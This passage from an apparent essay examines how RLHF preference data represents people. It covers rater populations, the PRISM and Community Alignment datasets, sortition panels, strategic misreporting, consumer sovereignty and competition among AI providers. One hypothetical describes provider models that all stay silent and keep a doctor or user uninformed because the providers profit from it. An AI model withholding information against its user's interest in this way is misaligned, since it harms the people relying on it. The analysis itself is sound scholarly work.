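Step 3 of the proxy argument holds that the raters stand for the people whom the model will affect. The relevant group could be the annotators a developer pays, the users active enough to leave ratings, the public of a country, or everyone affected. The last group includes people who may never use the system, such as pupils whose school marks their essays with a language model. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) adopt this widest reading in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They count the public at large among a system's stakeholders and note that stakeholders typically aren't annotators.

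Each common source of preference data weights these populations differently.

| Source | Whose choices enter | What gives one person more weight than another |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned labels | People whom the developer or a contractor hires | Completing more comparisons |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Users who bother to rate | Using the product more and rating more often |
| Public comparison sites | Visitors who like testing models | Voting more often |
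| Recruited panels | People in a survey firm's pool who accept an invitation | Quotas, and the number of comparisons unless the developer evens it out |

Some people's preferences can count far more than others'. HH, an early public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each. User ratings can be uneven because some people rate more often. If 100 people each rate one answer a month and two enthusiasts each rate 50, the two enthusiasts supply half the data. Where heavy use costs money, people who pay for more use can also rate more answers, which gives their preferences more weight.

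Filtering for quality also changes how much each person's preferences count. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from unvetted users and using a known performance gap between the compared models to help judge each user's reliability. This should screen out careless clicking, but it may also rate users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's answers as unreliable.

### Different raters, different winners

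For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings of language models' answers along with information about the people who gave them. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. The participants described themselves in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about controversial subjects or the participants' own values. Up to four models answered each opening question, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

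The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people ask more about coding and other practical tasks. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better there than in PRISM. The researchers suggest that differences in topics, participants or incentives could explain this. But topics can't explain all the disagreement between raters, because people also differed when they asked the same thing. One cluster of near-identical questions, "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

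Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how much sampling harms the people it leaves out. They let a small group pick the model it rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups picked worse models than larger ones. In the US sample, 100 men chose less well for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population's average than representative groups did, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would miss that loss.

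No choice of sample produced a model that most people wanted. The most popular model in the US sample won 45 per cent of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance among four answers. The models are now old, their answers were limited to about 50 words, and the simulation selected among finished models without training any. The finding about samples doesn't depend on how good the models were, though the size of the effect might.

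PRISM also included people whom user ratings miss, since about one participant in six had not, to their knowledge, used a language model before. But in the rating task they judged replies to their own questions, as any user would. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would want a model to behave when someone else is using it and they bear the consequences.

### The answers on offer

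Even a perfectly representative sample of the public can choose only among the answers it is shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, examines this limit using two dimensions on which values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one answer might be that faith can offer support, and another that healing takes time.

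The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each: two at opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced, and one that a Llama model gave by default. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, almost all the models' answers fell in the secular, self-expressive region, which contained only 41 per cent of the human scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

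The 41 per cent figure measures how far two sets of scores overlap. It doesn't mean that the other 59 per cent of people would dislike the models' answers. The human scores came from choices among answers selected to differ from one another, and the main analysis left out every case where someone picked the default answer. But an AI judge scored the models on whatever they wrote unprompted.

The models' similarity matters for training because developers usually sample several answers from a model and ask raters to pick one. On average, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead told a model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

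They tested what this does to a trained model by having an AI judge choose answers as a consistent supporter of one value would. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved a model towards the chosen value, and it beat its untrained version about as often as chance would predict. With answers that a single model had written to differ from one another, it won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore recruit a perfectly representative sample of the public and still learn almost nothing about this disagreement, because the answers on offer would not let raters express it.

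Zhang and colleagues used the second method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers don't call it representative because, unlike their YouGov survey, it isn't matched on education and region. PRISM and HH have one rater per question, whereas at least ten people judged each of 2,582 questions in Community Alignment, so researchers can directly observe disagreement about a single question.

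### What people ask for in their own words

People choosing between answers also cannot ask for something that none of the answers contains. PRISM's survey asked participants to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified all 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent of replies, and every other value appeared in fewer than a quarter.

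People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side presented so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts that others would find offensive. People also disagreed about whether a model should seem human. Fifteen per cent of participants mentioned this, of whom 57 per cent were in favour, 33 per cent were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Eleven per cent mentioned guardrails, such as refusals and content warnings. Of these, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent were against, with some undecided.

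The replies averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The coding also involved judgement. Two human coders reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that the participants from Africa all came from one country, which is a reason for caution about PRISM's regional rankings too.

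They conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture wishes this varied and conditional, such as a request that a model never swear unless the user asks. The conditional wishes may be less of a problem than they suggest, because a reward model scores an answer together with the question and so could learn that swearing is acceptable on request. But when two users send identical words, and one wants warmth while the other finds a friendly machine "very creepy", the reward model has no basis for scoring the same answer differently for each of them.

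Demographic quotas would only partly balance such a split. In an exploratory analysis, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a friendly, caring model, and people with graduate degrees were more likely to ask for truthfulness. Because these are only tendencies, a panel with the right number of men could still contain too few people who dislike human-like machines.

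### Choosing raters by lot

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, drawing a panel by lot so that it matches the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied this method to 1,394 PRISM raters, with quotas that followed the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota within the allowed tolerance had 145 members.

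They used the lottery in two ways. One version trained a model only on the comparisons of a single panel. The other kept all the raters and weighted each by the chance of selection. If Lᵢ is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, πᵢ is that rater's chance of a place and k is the size of the panel, then

expected loss for a randomly drawn panel = (1/k) · Σ πᵢLᵢ

The weighted version minimises the right-hand side directly. In effect, it trains on all the possible panels at once.

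Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and asked each model 3,000 questions based on a 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. An AI judge ranked the answers by how well they fitted the principles. At the largest size, the model trained on the panel beat the model trained on the full pool 61.8 per cent of the time, while the weighted version beat the full-pool model 52.0 per cent of the time. The order was the same at all three sizes.

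The larger gain is hard to credit to representation alone. The weighted version had the same demographic targets as the panel and ten times as many comparisons, yet it came only two points above an even split. The panel model was also trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool, because every model received the same number of training updates. When Sana and colleagues cut the panel model's training to compensate, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank only modestly. But their main experiments used one panel, and a different draw might have done better or worse. The weighted version's two-point gain could also have come from evening out how many comparisons each rater had supplied, since training on the full pool gave prolific raters more influence.

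The panel was also less representative of the United States than it looked on paper, since only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study. An AI judge found that the panel changed how the model answered, but no human raters checked whether Americans would prefer the result. The training method still fitted one model to everyone's pooled comparisons, so it kept the weaknesses of pooling.

### Why a rater might misreport

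Representation also depends on raters answering honestly, and some could gain by lying. In the car-ban example, the balanced answer B beats A, which argues for a ban, because every rater prefers B to the clumsy C. If 36 of the ban's 55 supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average vote share falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that the Borda count implicit in reward modelling gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences once they understand it.

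A single rater can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose a developer trains a model to give each of two answers as often as the pooled raters choose it. One of ten raters mildly prefers A and picks it 73 per cent of the time, while the other nine each pick it 40 per cent of the time. The model then gives A in 43.3 per cent of cases. If the first rater picks A every time, as though the preference were overwhelming, the model gives A in 46 per cent of cases. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves more generally that, under idealised assumptions, a rater always does better by overstating the strength of a preference, and that there is no best amount of exaggeration.

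If everyone exaggerated to the limit, each rater would cast a firm vote on every pair, and nobody could gain by exaggerating further. But the votes would no longer carry the information about how much people care that honest wavering partly reveals. A developer who trains the model to favour the top-scoring answer would still face the car-ban manoeuvre.

According to the same paper, manipulation is not a major issue for present chatbots. Paid annotators usually have little reason to care about one model's politics and may never know which product their labels shape. The paper's concern is systems that make more consequential decisions, where people with a stake in the result will have a motive to steer it. Openly recruited panels could also increase the risk, because members who know they are shaping a model's behaviour have more reason to try to manipulate it.

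### The price of honesty

Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model RLHF as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. It implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. That person may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two options may both be almost worthless. In the worst case, a strategyproof rule with k raters therefore achieves at most 1/k of the achievable average benefit, or 1 per cent for a panel of 100, however much data the developer collects.

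Methods that ignore strategic behavior by raters can also do badly in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which a single rater ruins the result of one existing method, designed for diverse preferences, by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

A proposed compromise uses medians. The developer estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters give warmth a weight of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. If the last rater exaggerates the 5 to 50, the average rises from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method allows for estimation error by judging each possible model under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. However, a median gives a sincere rater with unusually strong feelings no more influence than a rater who is exaggerating.

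The guarantee is approximate and rests on strong assumptions. Preferences must add up across known features, and the developer must be able to adjust the model's average level of each feature independently. It also takes a lot of data from every rater. With k raters, d features and n comparisons each, the proven limit on the loss grows roughly as

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

with a further factor in the second term for how well the comparisons cover good behaviour. To stop that term growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater must supply four times as many comparisons. The median rater supplied 19 in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

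*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies a simpler rule, which answers each question as a randomly drawn rater would wish. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a report counts only when its rater is drawn, and a false report would then give that rater a worse answer. A developer can usually build this lottery into a single model that gives everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery itself. However, the rule's worst-case loss has no limit, because if a few people care intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes, the lottery will usually side with the majority. In simulations using preferences estimated from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, this pattern did not arise and the rule lost only part of the achievable benefit. Some annotators still fared worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random, but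 this also happened under RLHF and under the rule that maximised total benefit.

Payments offer another way to encourage honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule under which truthful crowdworkers gain more influence or money over many rounds than those who misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that can reward honest opinions even when nobody can check them. The simplest pay people for matching someone else's answer. That works well for catching inattention, but a rater with an unusual opinion would earn more by guessing the majority's. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider such schemes often impractical.

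### Mirroring the public

Even if a developer solved all these problems and obtained honest choices from a perfectly representative sample of the public, so that Step 3 held for that public, the model's answers could still be wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. A representative sample includes people with mistaken beliefs in proportion to their numbers, but the number of people who believe a claim does not affect whether it is true.

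On a question such as compulsory voting, where informed people disagree about values, a developer may hope for a legitimate answer, meaning one that people have reason to accept even if they would have chosen differently. Such an answer may still be wrong, since a fair vote can produce a mistake. An expert committee might give the correct answer but have no authority to decide for others.

Resembling the public doesn't by itself give raters that authority. Sana and colleagues say that demographic representativeness falls short of full democratic legitimacy, partly because quotas are imperfect proxies for values. The panel members in their experiment had not agreed to represent anyone, and the raters in an ordinary dataset answer questions that a developer chose for a purpose the developer controls. Kirk and colleagues describe participation in PRISM as "thin", since people who give feedback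 seldom share in the profits and have no assurance that anyone will act on it. Bachmann and colleagues want collective input to begin earlier, with the decision whether to build a system for a given use. A rater comparing two answers from an essay-marking model, for example, cannot say that the school should not use such a model.

Proportional representation may not be the right aim. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the public would get about 1 per cent of the weight in deciding how a model describes that group, although its members know most about the harm those descriptions can cause and bear most of it. Giving them more weight would make the sample less representative but perhaps fairer. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages, and argue that people should choose those weights democratically too. Sampling can't determine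 who should take part in that decision, because someone has to define the population before drawing a sample.

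## Consumer sovereignty and the case for giving people what they choose

A developer who pools people's preferences must decide how much weight to give each person. A shoe shop avoids this problem because each customer can buy a different pair. The doctrine of consumer sovereignty extends this reasoning to production as a whole, and some AI researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

The economist William Harold Hutt put the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" into print in 1934 and defined it two years later in *Economists and the Public*. *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, by Desmarais-Tremblay, quotes his definition, which says that a consumer is sovereign as long as he has not handed his power to buy, or to refuse to buy, to political institutions "for authoritarian use". Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems. He proposed measuring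 what production achieves only by how far it is "a response to consumers' will", in a passage quoted by the blogger DBx (2019) in *quotation of the day 2911*.

One early reviewer, Fraser, admitted that he could not understand the idea, and another, Jacob Viner, thought the book would have been clearer if Hutt had written about individuals instead of consumers. Hutt replied to Fraser in 1940 that the idea covered all human preferences about ends that compete for scarce means. By this definition, a carpenter who takes a badly paid job because he enjoys it is consuming part of his own labour.

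The doctrine's claim about control, that consumers should decide what firms produce, is separate from its claim about welfare, that they are the best judges of what is good for them. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, on the grounds that people are entitled to direct production even when they choose badly. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt's main concern was who holds power in a free society, and he paid only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency.

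As the encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* points out, people also use the term descriptively, to mean that firms in a free market respond to what consumers want. How well they respond is a separate question. Hutt thought a strong state was needed to enforce competition. Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, complained that writers were treating consumers' sovereignty as an ideal and faulting the free market for falling short of it.

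A developer who trains on preference data relies on the claim about welfare and largely drops the claim about control. Shoppers can refuse to buy a product they dislike, and enough refusals will put the firm out of business, but a rater who dislikes both answers usually has to pick one anyway, and the developer decides how to use that choice. Users who cancel a subscription have power closer to what Hutt described.

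### Reasons to defer to people's choices

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) lists three premises that the economist Douglas Bernheim finds in standard welfare economics. The first is that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being. The second is that our judgements follow coherent, stable preferences. The third is that those preferences guide our choices and that we choose in order to benefit ourselves.

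The case for the first premise is mostly about knowledge. John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, while society has to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the individual. Bernheim adds that we know how we feel and that others can only guess. Gift-giving provides some evidence for this. In 2005 the economist Joel Waldfogel reported that people valued their own purchases about 18 per cent more than gifts from friends and family, who presumably knew them well and wished them well. However, some choices, such as choosing a pension, are harder than the choice of a scarf. Sunstein points out that a chooser has to predict how an option will turn out, and that knowing how you feel now may not tell you how you will feel later.

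Another argument for letting people choose is that an official may be right that someone is making a mistake and still choose worse for them, because the official applies one rule to thousands of people or has different interests. The economist Abba Lerner remembered a teacher telling him "You do not want that" just after he had said he did. He wrote that he would have minded less if she had told him that he couldn't have it or that it was wicked to want it. The same suspicion is reasonable when an AI company claims to know what its users really want, because the company profits more from some answers than others.

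The argument from liberty doesn't depend on people choosing well. Sunstein quotes Bernheim's remark that his own views about his life are paramount because it is his life, and cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's concern for people's self-respect as choosers. If this argument works, proof that someone chose badly doesn't give anyone else the right to overrule them. But the argument covers only choices about the chooser's own life.

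Friedrich Hayek and other defenders of markets also argue that competition discovers wants nobody could have listed in advance. Firms try new products, buyers accept or reject them, and losses force firms to drop the failures. Markets therefore avoid two limits of preference data, because a new firm can offer something nobody yet sells and a buyer can show how much something matters by paying more. The argument is weaker for things people can't judge even after buying them, such as legal advice that nobody ever tests in court.

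### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every equilibrium of a competitive market is efficient in this sense. The proof is short when people trade only goods that already exist.

Let p be the prices, and let eᵢ be the goods that person i starts with, so that p·eᵢ is what i can spend. In equilibrium, everyone has the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Now suppose that some other allocation x′ would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. Anyone who prefers their new bundle must have been unable to afford it, so

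p·x′ᵢ > p·eᵢ

Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they could spend, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the change to get something even better. Adding everyone up gives

p·Σx′ᵢ > p·Σeᵢ

The new allocation therefore costs more than all the goods in existence, so there aren't enough goods to provide it.

This holds only if people take prices as given, which rules out monopoly, and there is a market for everything they care about. Each person's preferences must also depend only on their own consumption, so the proof fails if one person's purchase fills another's house with smoke. The proof treats preferences as fixed, whether or not advertising created them. "Better off" means only that people get more of what they prefer, so concluding that the market serves their welfare requires the further premise that they prefer what is good for them.

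Which outcome is efficient also depends on how money is distributed at the start. Suppose a joinery has time to make either ten school desks or one dining table. Ten households have 100 each and would spend all of it on a desk. An eleventh buyer has 2,000 and would pay up to 1,500 for the table. The ten households can offer at most 1,000 in total, so the joinery makes the table. This is efficient, because they can't afford to compensate the buyer for giving it up. If the same 3,000 had been divided equally, the eleventh buyer could have bid only about 273. The joinery would then have made the desks, and that would also have been efficient. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to the other.

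People who describe purchases as votes sometimes call buying "dollar voting". The ten households would win an election between desks and the table by ten votes to one, but they lose in the market because one person has twice as much money as all of them together. Desmarais-Tremblay notes that Hutt's concept rests on an analogy between buying and voting, and that Hutt believed the community controlled production and consisted mainly of poor people. The poor would control production only if they also did most of the spending. Many economists reply that a government can redistribute money and then let people buy what they like. This defends people's freedom to choose what they buy, but it requires a political decision about how much money each person should have.

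### When people choose badly or inconsistently

Sunstein describes a car buyer who turns down a package with a rear-view camera because it costs $75, and a healthy man in his thirties who ignores a pandemic because he doesn't expect to fall ill. Both may be misinformed or too optimistic. Other findings cast doubt on the premise that preferences are stable. People can end up with very different arrangements depending on whether they have to opt in or opt out, and it is hard to say which arrangement they prefer.

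Bernheim tries to save the first premise by distinguishing what people want for its own sake from their beliefs about how to get it. In his example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the box that contains a pear. Correcting her indirect judgement about the boxes respects her aims, because it leaves in place her direct judgement that apples are better. Sunstein calls this kind of correction "means paternalism" and compares it to satellite navigation, where the driver still picks the destination.

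The distinction matters for preference data because many raters' choices are like Norma's. A rater who prefers one of two answers about a rash probably wants to know what is wrong and believes that this answer is more likely to be right. If her belief is false, a developer who trains the model to give that answer is acting on her mistake and working against her aim.

Sunstein has two doubts about relying on direct judgements. Few judgements in policy are direct, since even a taste for apples may rest on beliefs about health or enjoyment. People can also be wrong about ends, as when someone gives up years of life for something that wouldn't be worth it on any plausible view of welfare. As a working presumption, he proposes that regulators respect choices that affect only the chooser, provided the chooser has enough information and is sufficiently free from bias. Strong evidence that a choice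 will make the chooser's life go worse can override this presumption. He offers it as a practical rule for people who disagree about what welfare is. It doesn't specify how much information is enough, and much of the argument in any particular case will be about that.

Governments already override some choices. In the 1950s, the economist Richard Musgrave introduced the term "merit goods" for things such as school meals that a government may supply or subsidise because it thinks people would otherwise consume too little of them. Hutt had little sympathy for claims about needs that ignored demand. In a 1936 exchange of letters in The Spectator, a critic quoted him as saying that his discussion of consumers' sovereignty gave meaning to the "otherwise meaningless terms" needs and sacrifices. A later comparison of two aid programmes in poor Mexican villages, one giving food and the other cash,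 found no sign that cash led people to eat less healthily. A tutoring model that refuses to write a pupil's essay is a kind of merit good. The case for it is stronger than the case for food parcels, because granting the pupil's wish to avoid the work would stop the lessons from helping.

Robert Sugden, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), defends markets without assuming that people have coherent preferences. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is there. Many behavioural economists would ask which she would choose if she were free from error. Sugden objects that they are assuming a rational agent hidden inside her, with a settled view of cake and fruit, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in one. He values opportunity instead. Adding options to those she already has never reduces her opportunity, whatever she turns out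 to want. He argues that competitive markets do well by this standard even if people's wants are unstable, because somebody can profit by offering any trade that others are willing to make.

One difficulty for consumer sovereignty is that some people want fewer options, such as a smoker who asks friends not to offer cigarettes. Businesses can sell some forms of self-restraint, including apps that lock a phone, but they will also sell ways around them.

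Sugden's argument supports letting people choose, but not predicting their choices and then choosing for them. If a rater has no settled preference between two answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in many of their inconsistent cases, a reward model has nothing stable to estimate. A developer who removes one of the answers because it scored lower also reduces the user's opportunities.

### Competition among AI providers

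The most direct way to apply consumer sovereignty to AI is to let users choose among different models or give each user a personal version. This could avoid much of the pooling that step 4 of the proxy argument depends on. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition would give a user the benefits of a perfectly aligned model even though no provider sells one.

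In their model, a user must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment without being sure what is wrong with the patient. The AI providers have relevant information, and each commits to a way its AI will answer questions. The user knows how the AIs behave, consults them, and then acts. Provider i gains Uᵢ(a, y) from the result, which may differ greatly from the user's benefit, u(a, y).

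The main assumption, which they call market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' objectives comes close to the user's. There must be weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, a constant c and an error ε such that, for every action and state,

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

Their example is a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose that the first company's drug is better for a certain patient, and that each company counts a sale of its own drug as worth an extra 0.2:

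| | Benefit to patient | Company 1 | Company 2 | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Company 2 would rather sell the worse drug. But the companies' average exceeds the patient's benefit by 0.1 for both drugs, so the error is zero when c = −0.1. The biases cancel because each sale benefits only one company.

To see why this helps the doctor, consider an equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its own model while the others keep theirs. Let V be the expected benefit that the user would get from a perfectly aligned model, and suppose that a switch to that model would have the same result whichever provider made it. Since no provider gains by switching,

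E_switch[Uᵢ] ≤ E_equilibrium[Uᵢ] for every i

Multiply each inequality by wᵢ and add them up. By market alignment, each side is then within ε of the user's own benefit, apart from the constant c, which cancels. The user's benefit after the switch is at least V, so

E_equilibrium[u] ≥ V − 2ε

Collina and colleagues obtain guarantees of this kind in three settings. In the simplest, the user consults all the models, and a perfectly aligned model could have shown her the best action. The second covers users who report their beliefs honestly and sometimes pick a slightly worse action, but its guarantee allows for further losses and usually requires an assumption about how the two sides' information overlaps. In the third, the user tests every model and then deals only with the best one, as a hospital might sign a contract with one supplier. This guarantee needs no further assumptions about information.

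### Biases that providers share

Competition can't remove a bias that every provider has. Suppose each drug company instead gains 0.1 from any prescription, whoever makes the drug, and a few patients would do 0.05 better with no drug. For those patients, every company still prefers a prescription by 0.05. No company gains by warning the doctor, so there can be an equilibrium where she never finds out, and switching models won't help her. Here ε is 0.05, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.1. AI companies would be in a similar position if they all earned more when users spent longer talking to their models.

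Collina and colleagues suggest that market alignment could also come about by accident, if every developer aims at the user's interests and each errs in a different direction. Their formula shows that with ten possible actions and ten states, 1,659 independent models would be enough to bring ε down to 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. Fewer might be enough, but the errors have to be independent, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way.

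The empirical tests are encouraging for mixtures of models but provide less evidence about companies. In one, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of ratings had about 71 per cent less squared error, measured against average human ratings, than the best single set. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the reduction was about 52 per cent, although there a language model also simulated the human. Combinations of nine models also matched real people's survey answers better than any single model did. But these experiments measured models' answers, not what providers want, which is the subject of the theorem. Two companies could sell models that express quite different opinions and still profit from the same habits in their users.

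The theory also requires the user to understand how each model behaves, draw the right conclusions from its answers and, in the third setting, correctly identify the model that serves her best. Mill thought that people know their own circumstances, but judging several expert systems in a field where one needs their help is much harder. A user could easily repeat Norma's mistake about the boxes.

### One model for each user

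*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends that analysis from one user, or many who want the same thing, to users who want different things. It assumes that each provider's objective splits into parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's benefit is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. If providers can offer every user a different model, each user does nearly as well in any equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned model that used only the information the providers have in common. A provider can win over a badly served user with a better offer while leaving everyone else's model unchanged. The result still holds if some providers violate the assumption, as long as a suitable group of others satisfies it.

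Without personalisation, the same assumption guarantees very little. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example in which two users each gain 1 by acting correctly on a fact that only the providers know, and 0.01 by doing nothing. Guessing gains them less than 0.01 on average. In one version of the example, provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing, while provider 2 gains 1/3 if user 2 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 1 does nothing. If each provider has to give both users the same model, it gains 1/3 by revealing the fact and 2/3 by staying silent, so both stay silent and each user gets 0.01. With personal models, provider 1 informs user 1 and provider 2 informs user 2. Both users then get 1, and each provider gets only 1/3 because it can't stop the other from informing the user it wants to keep uninformed.

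A single shared model can still work under the stronger assumption that each provider's objective is a weighted sum of the users' benefits, if the provider can also reveal everything it knows. But one new user with different preferences can remove that guarantee for everyone else. With personal models, existing users keep their guarantee when a new user arrives.

Collina and colleagues tested both assumptions on survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The stronger assumption's error was about 30 to 40 per cent larger than the weaker one's. The weaker assumption still fitted some groups less well than others, and among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. Personalisation also requires a provider to know who it is dealing with, through memory of past conversations or some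 other profile, which many users may not want.

### Disagreements that personal choice leaves open

In both papers, as in Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, one user's choice never affects anyone else's benefit. That assumption fails when a landlord uses a model to screen tenants. The landlord can try several models and pick the one that best protects the rent, and competition may serve every landlord very well. The applicants aren't the customers, so they have no say, even though the model's mistakes can leave them without a home. The philosopher Jon Elster accepted consumer sovereignty only for choices that affect nobody but the chooser.

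Personal choice can also leave every user worse off by their own standards. Suppose each job applicant can choose between a model that describes their experience accurately and one that exaggerates it. Exaggerating improves an applicant's chances whatever the others do. But when everyone does it, employers stop believing applications, nobody gains an advantage, and good candidates find it harder to prove they are good. All the applicants might prefer that no model exaggerated, but none of them can bring that about by switching models. They would need a rule that applied to every model, and a way to decide on one together.

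## Democracy modelled as a market in equilibrium

If every job applicant's model exaggerates, the applicants need a rule that binds them all, and in a democracy people usually make such rules through elected representatives. Some economists and political scientists model this process as a market too, in which parties supply policies, votes take the place of money, and competition between parties determines which policy everyone gets. If the comparison holds, elections reveal what voters want much as sales reveal what shoppers want. The proxy argument similarly goes from many separate choices to one result for a whole population.

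### Competing for votes

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wanted to replace an older account of democracy, which he describes in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (Schumpeter, 2006), a chapter reprinted from his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. In this account, there is a common good that any normal person can recognise through rational argument, and the people pursue it by electing representatives to carry out their will.

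In *Démocratie de la demande versus démocratie de l'offre*, a study of how economists compare democracy with markets, Chirat (2020) quotes Schumpeter's definition of democracy as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to make political decisions by competing for the people's votes. The definition does not refer to a common good. Schumpeter likened parties to department stores and thought that political competition, like business competition, was almost never perfect but never wholly absent.

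Anthony Downs turned the comparison into a formal model in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). According to Waligorski's *The Political Theory of Conservative Economists* (1990), Downs assumed that people act mainly for selfish ends. In the model, each voter supports the party whose policies would benefit them most. Parties choose whatever policies will win them office, so a government resembles a business that sells policies for votes. In the simplest version, information is free and complete, and every policy has a place on a line from left to right.

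The political scientist Robert Dahl and other pluralists extended the model to the period between elections, when organised groups compete to influence the government. A voter who is a tenant, a cyclist and a parent may support a different group for each of these interests. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson, a leading critic of the model, observes in *Market Concepts in Political Theory* (1961) that it usually assumes parties and groups respond to the shifting, independent wishes of individuals. This assumption is necessary if the system is to count as tolerably democratic.

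### Why two parties converge

Suppose five voters are deciding what share of a town's budget to spend on parks. They want 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 per cent respectively, and each votes for the party whose proposal is closest. If one party proposes 2 per cent and the other 8, the first wins by three votes to two. The second party can then win by moving to 3.5, which is closer to what the voters at 3, 8 and 9 want. The first can win back the voter at 3 by proposing 3.

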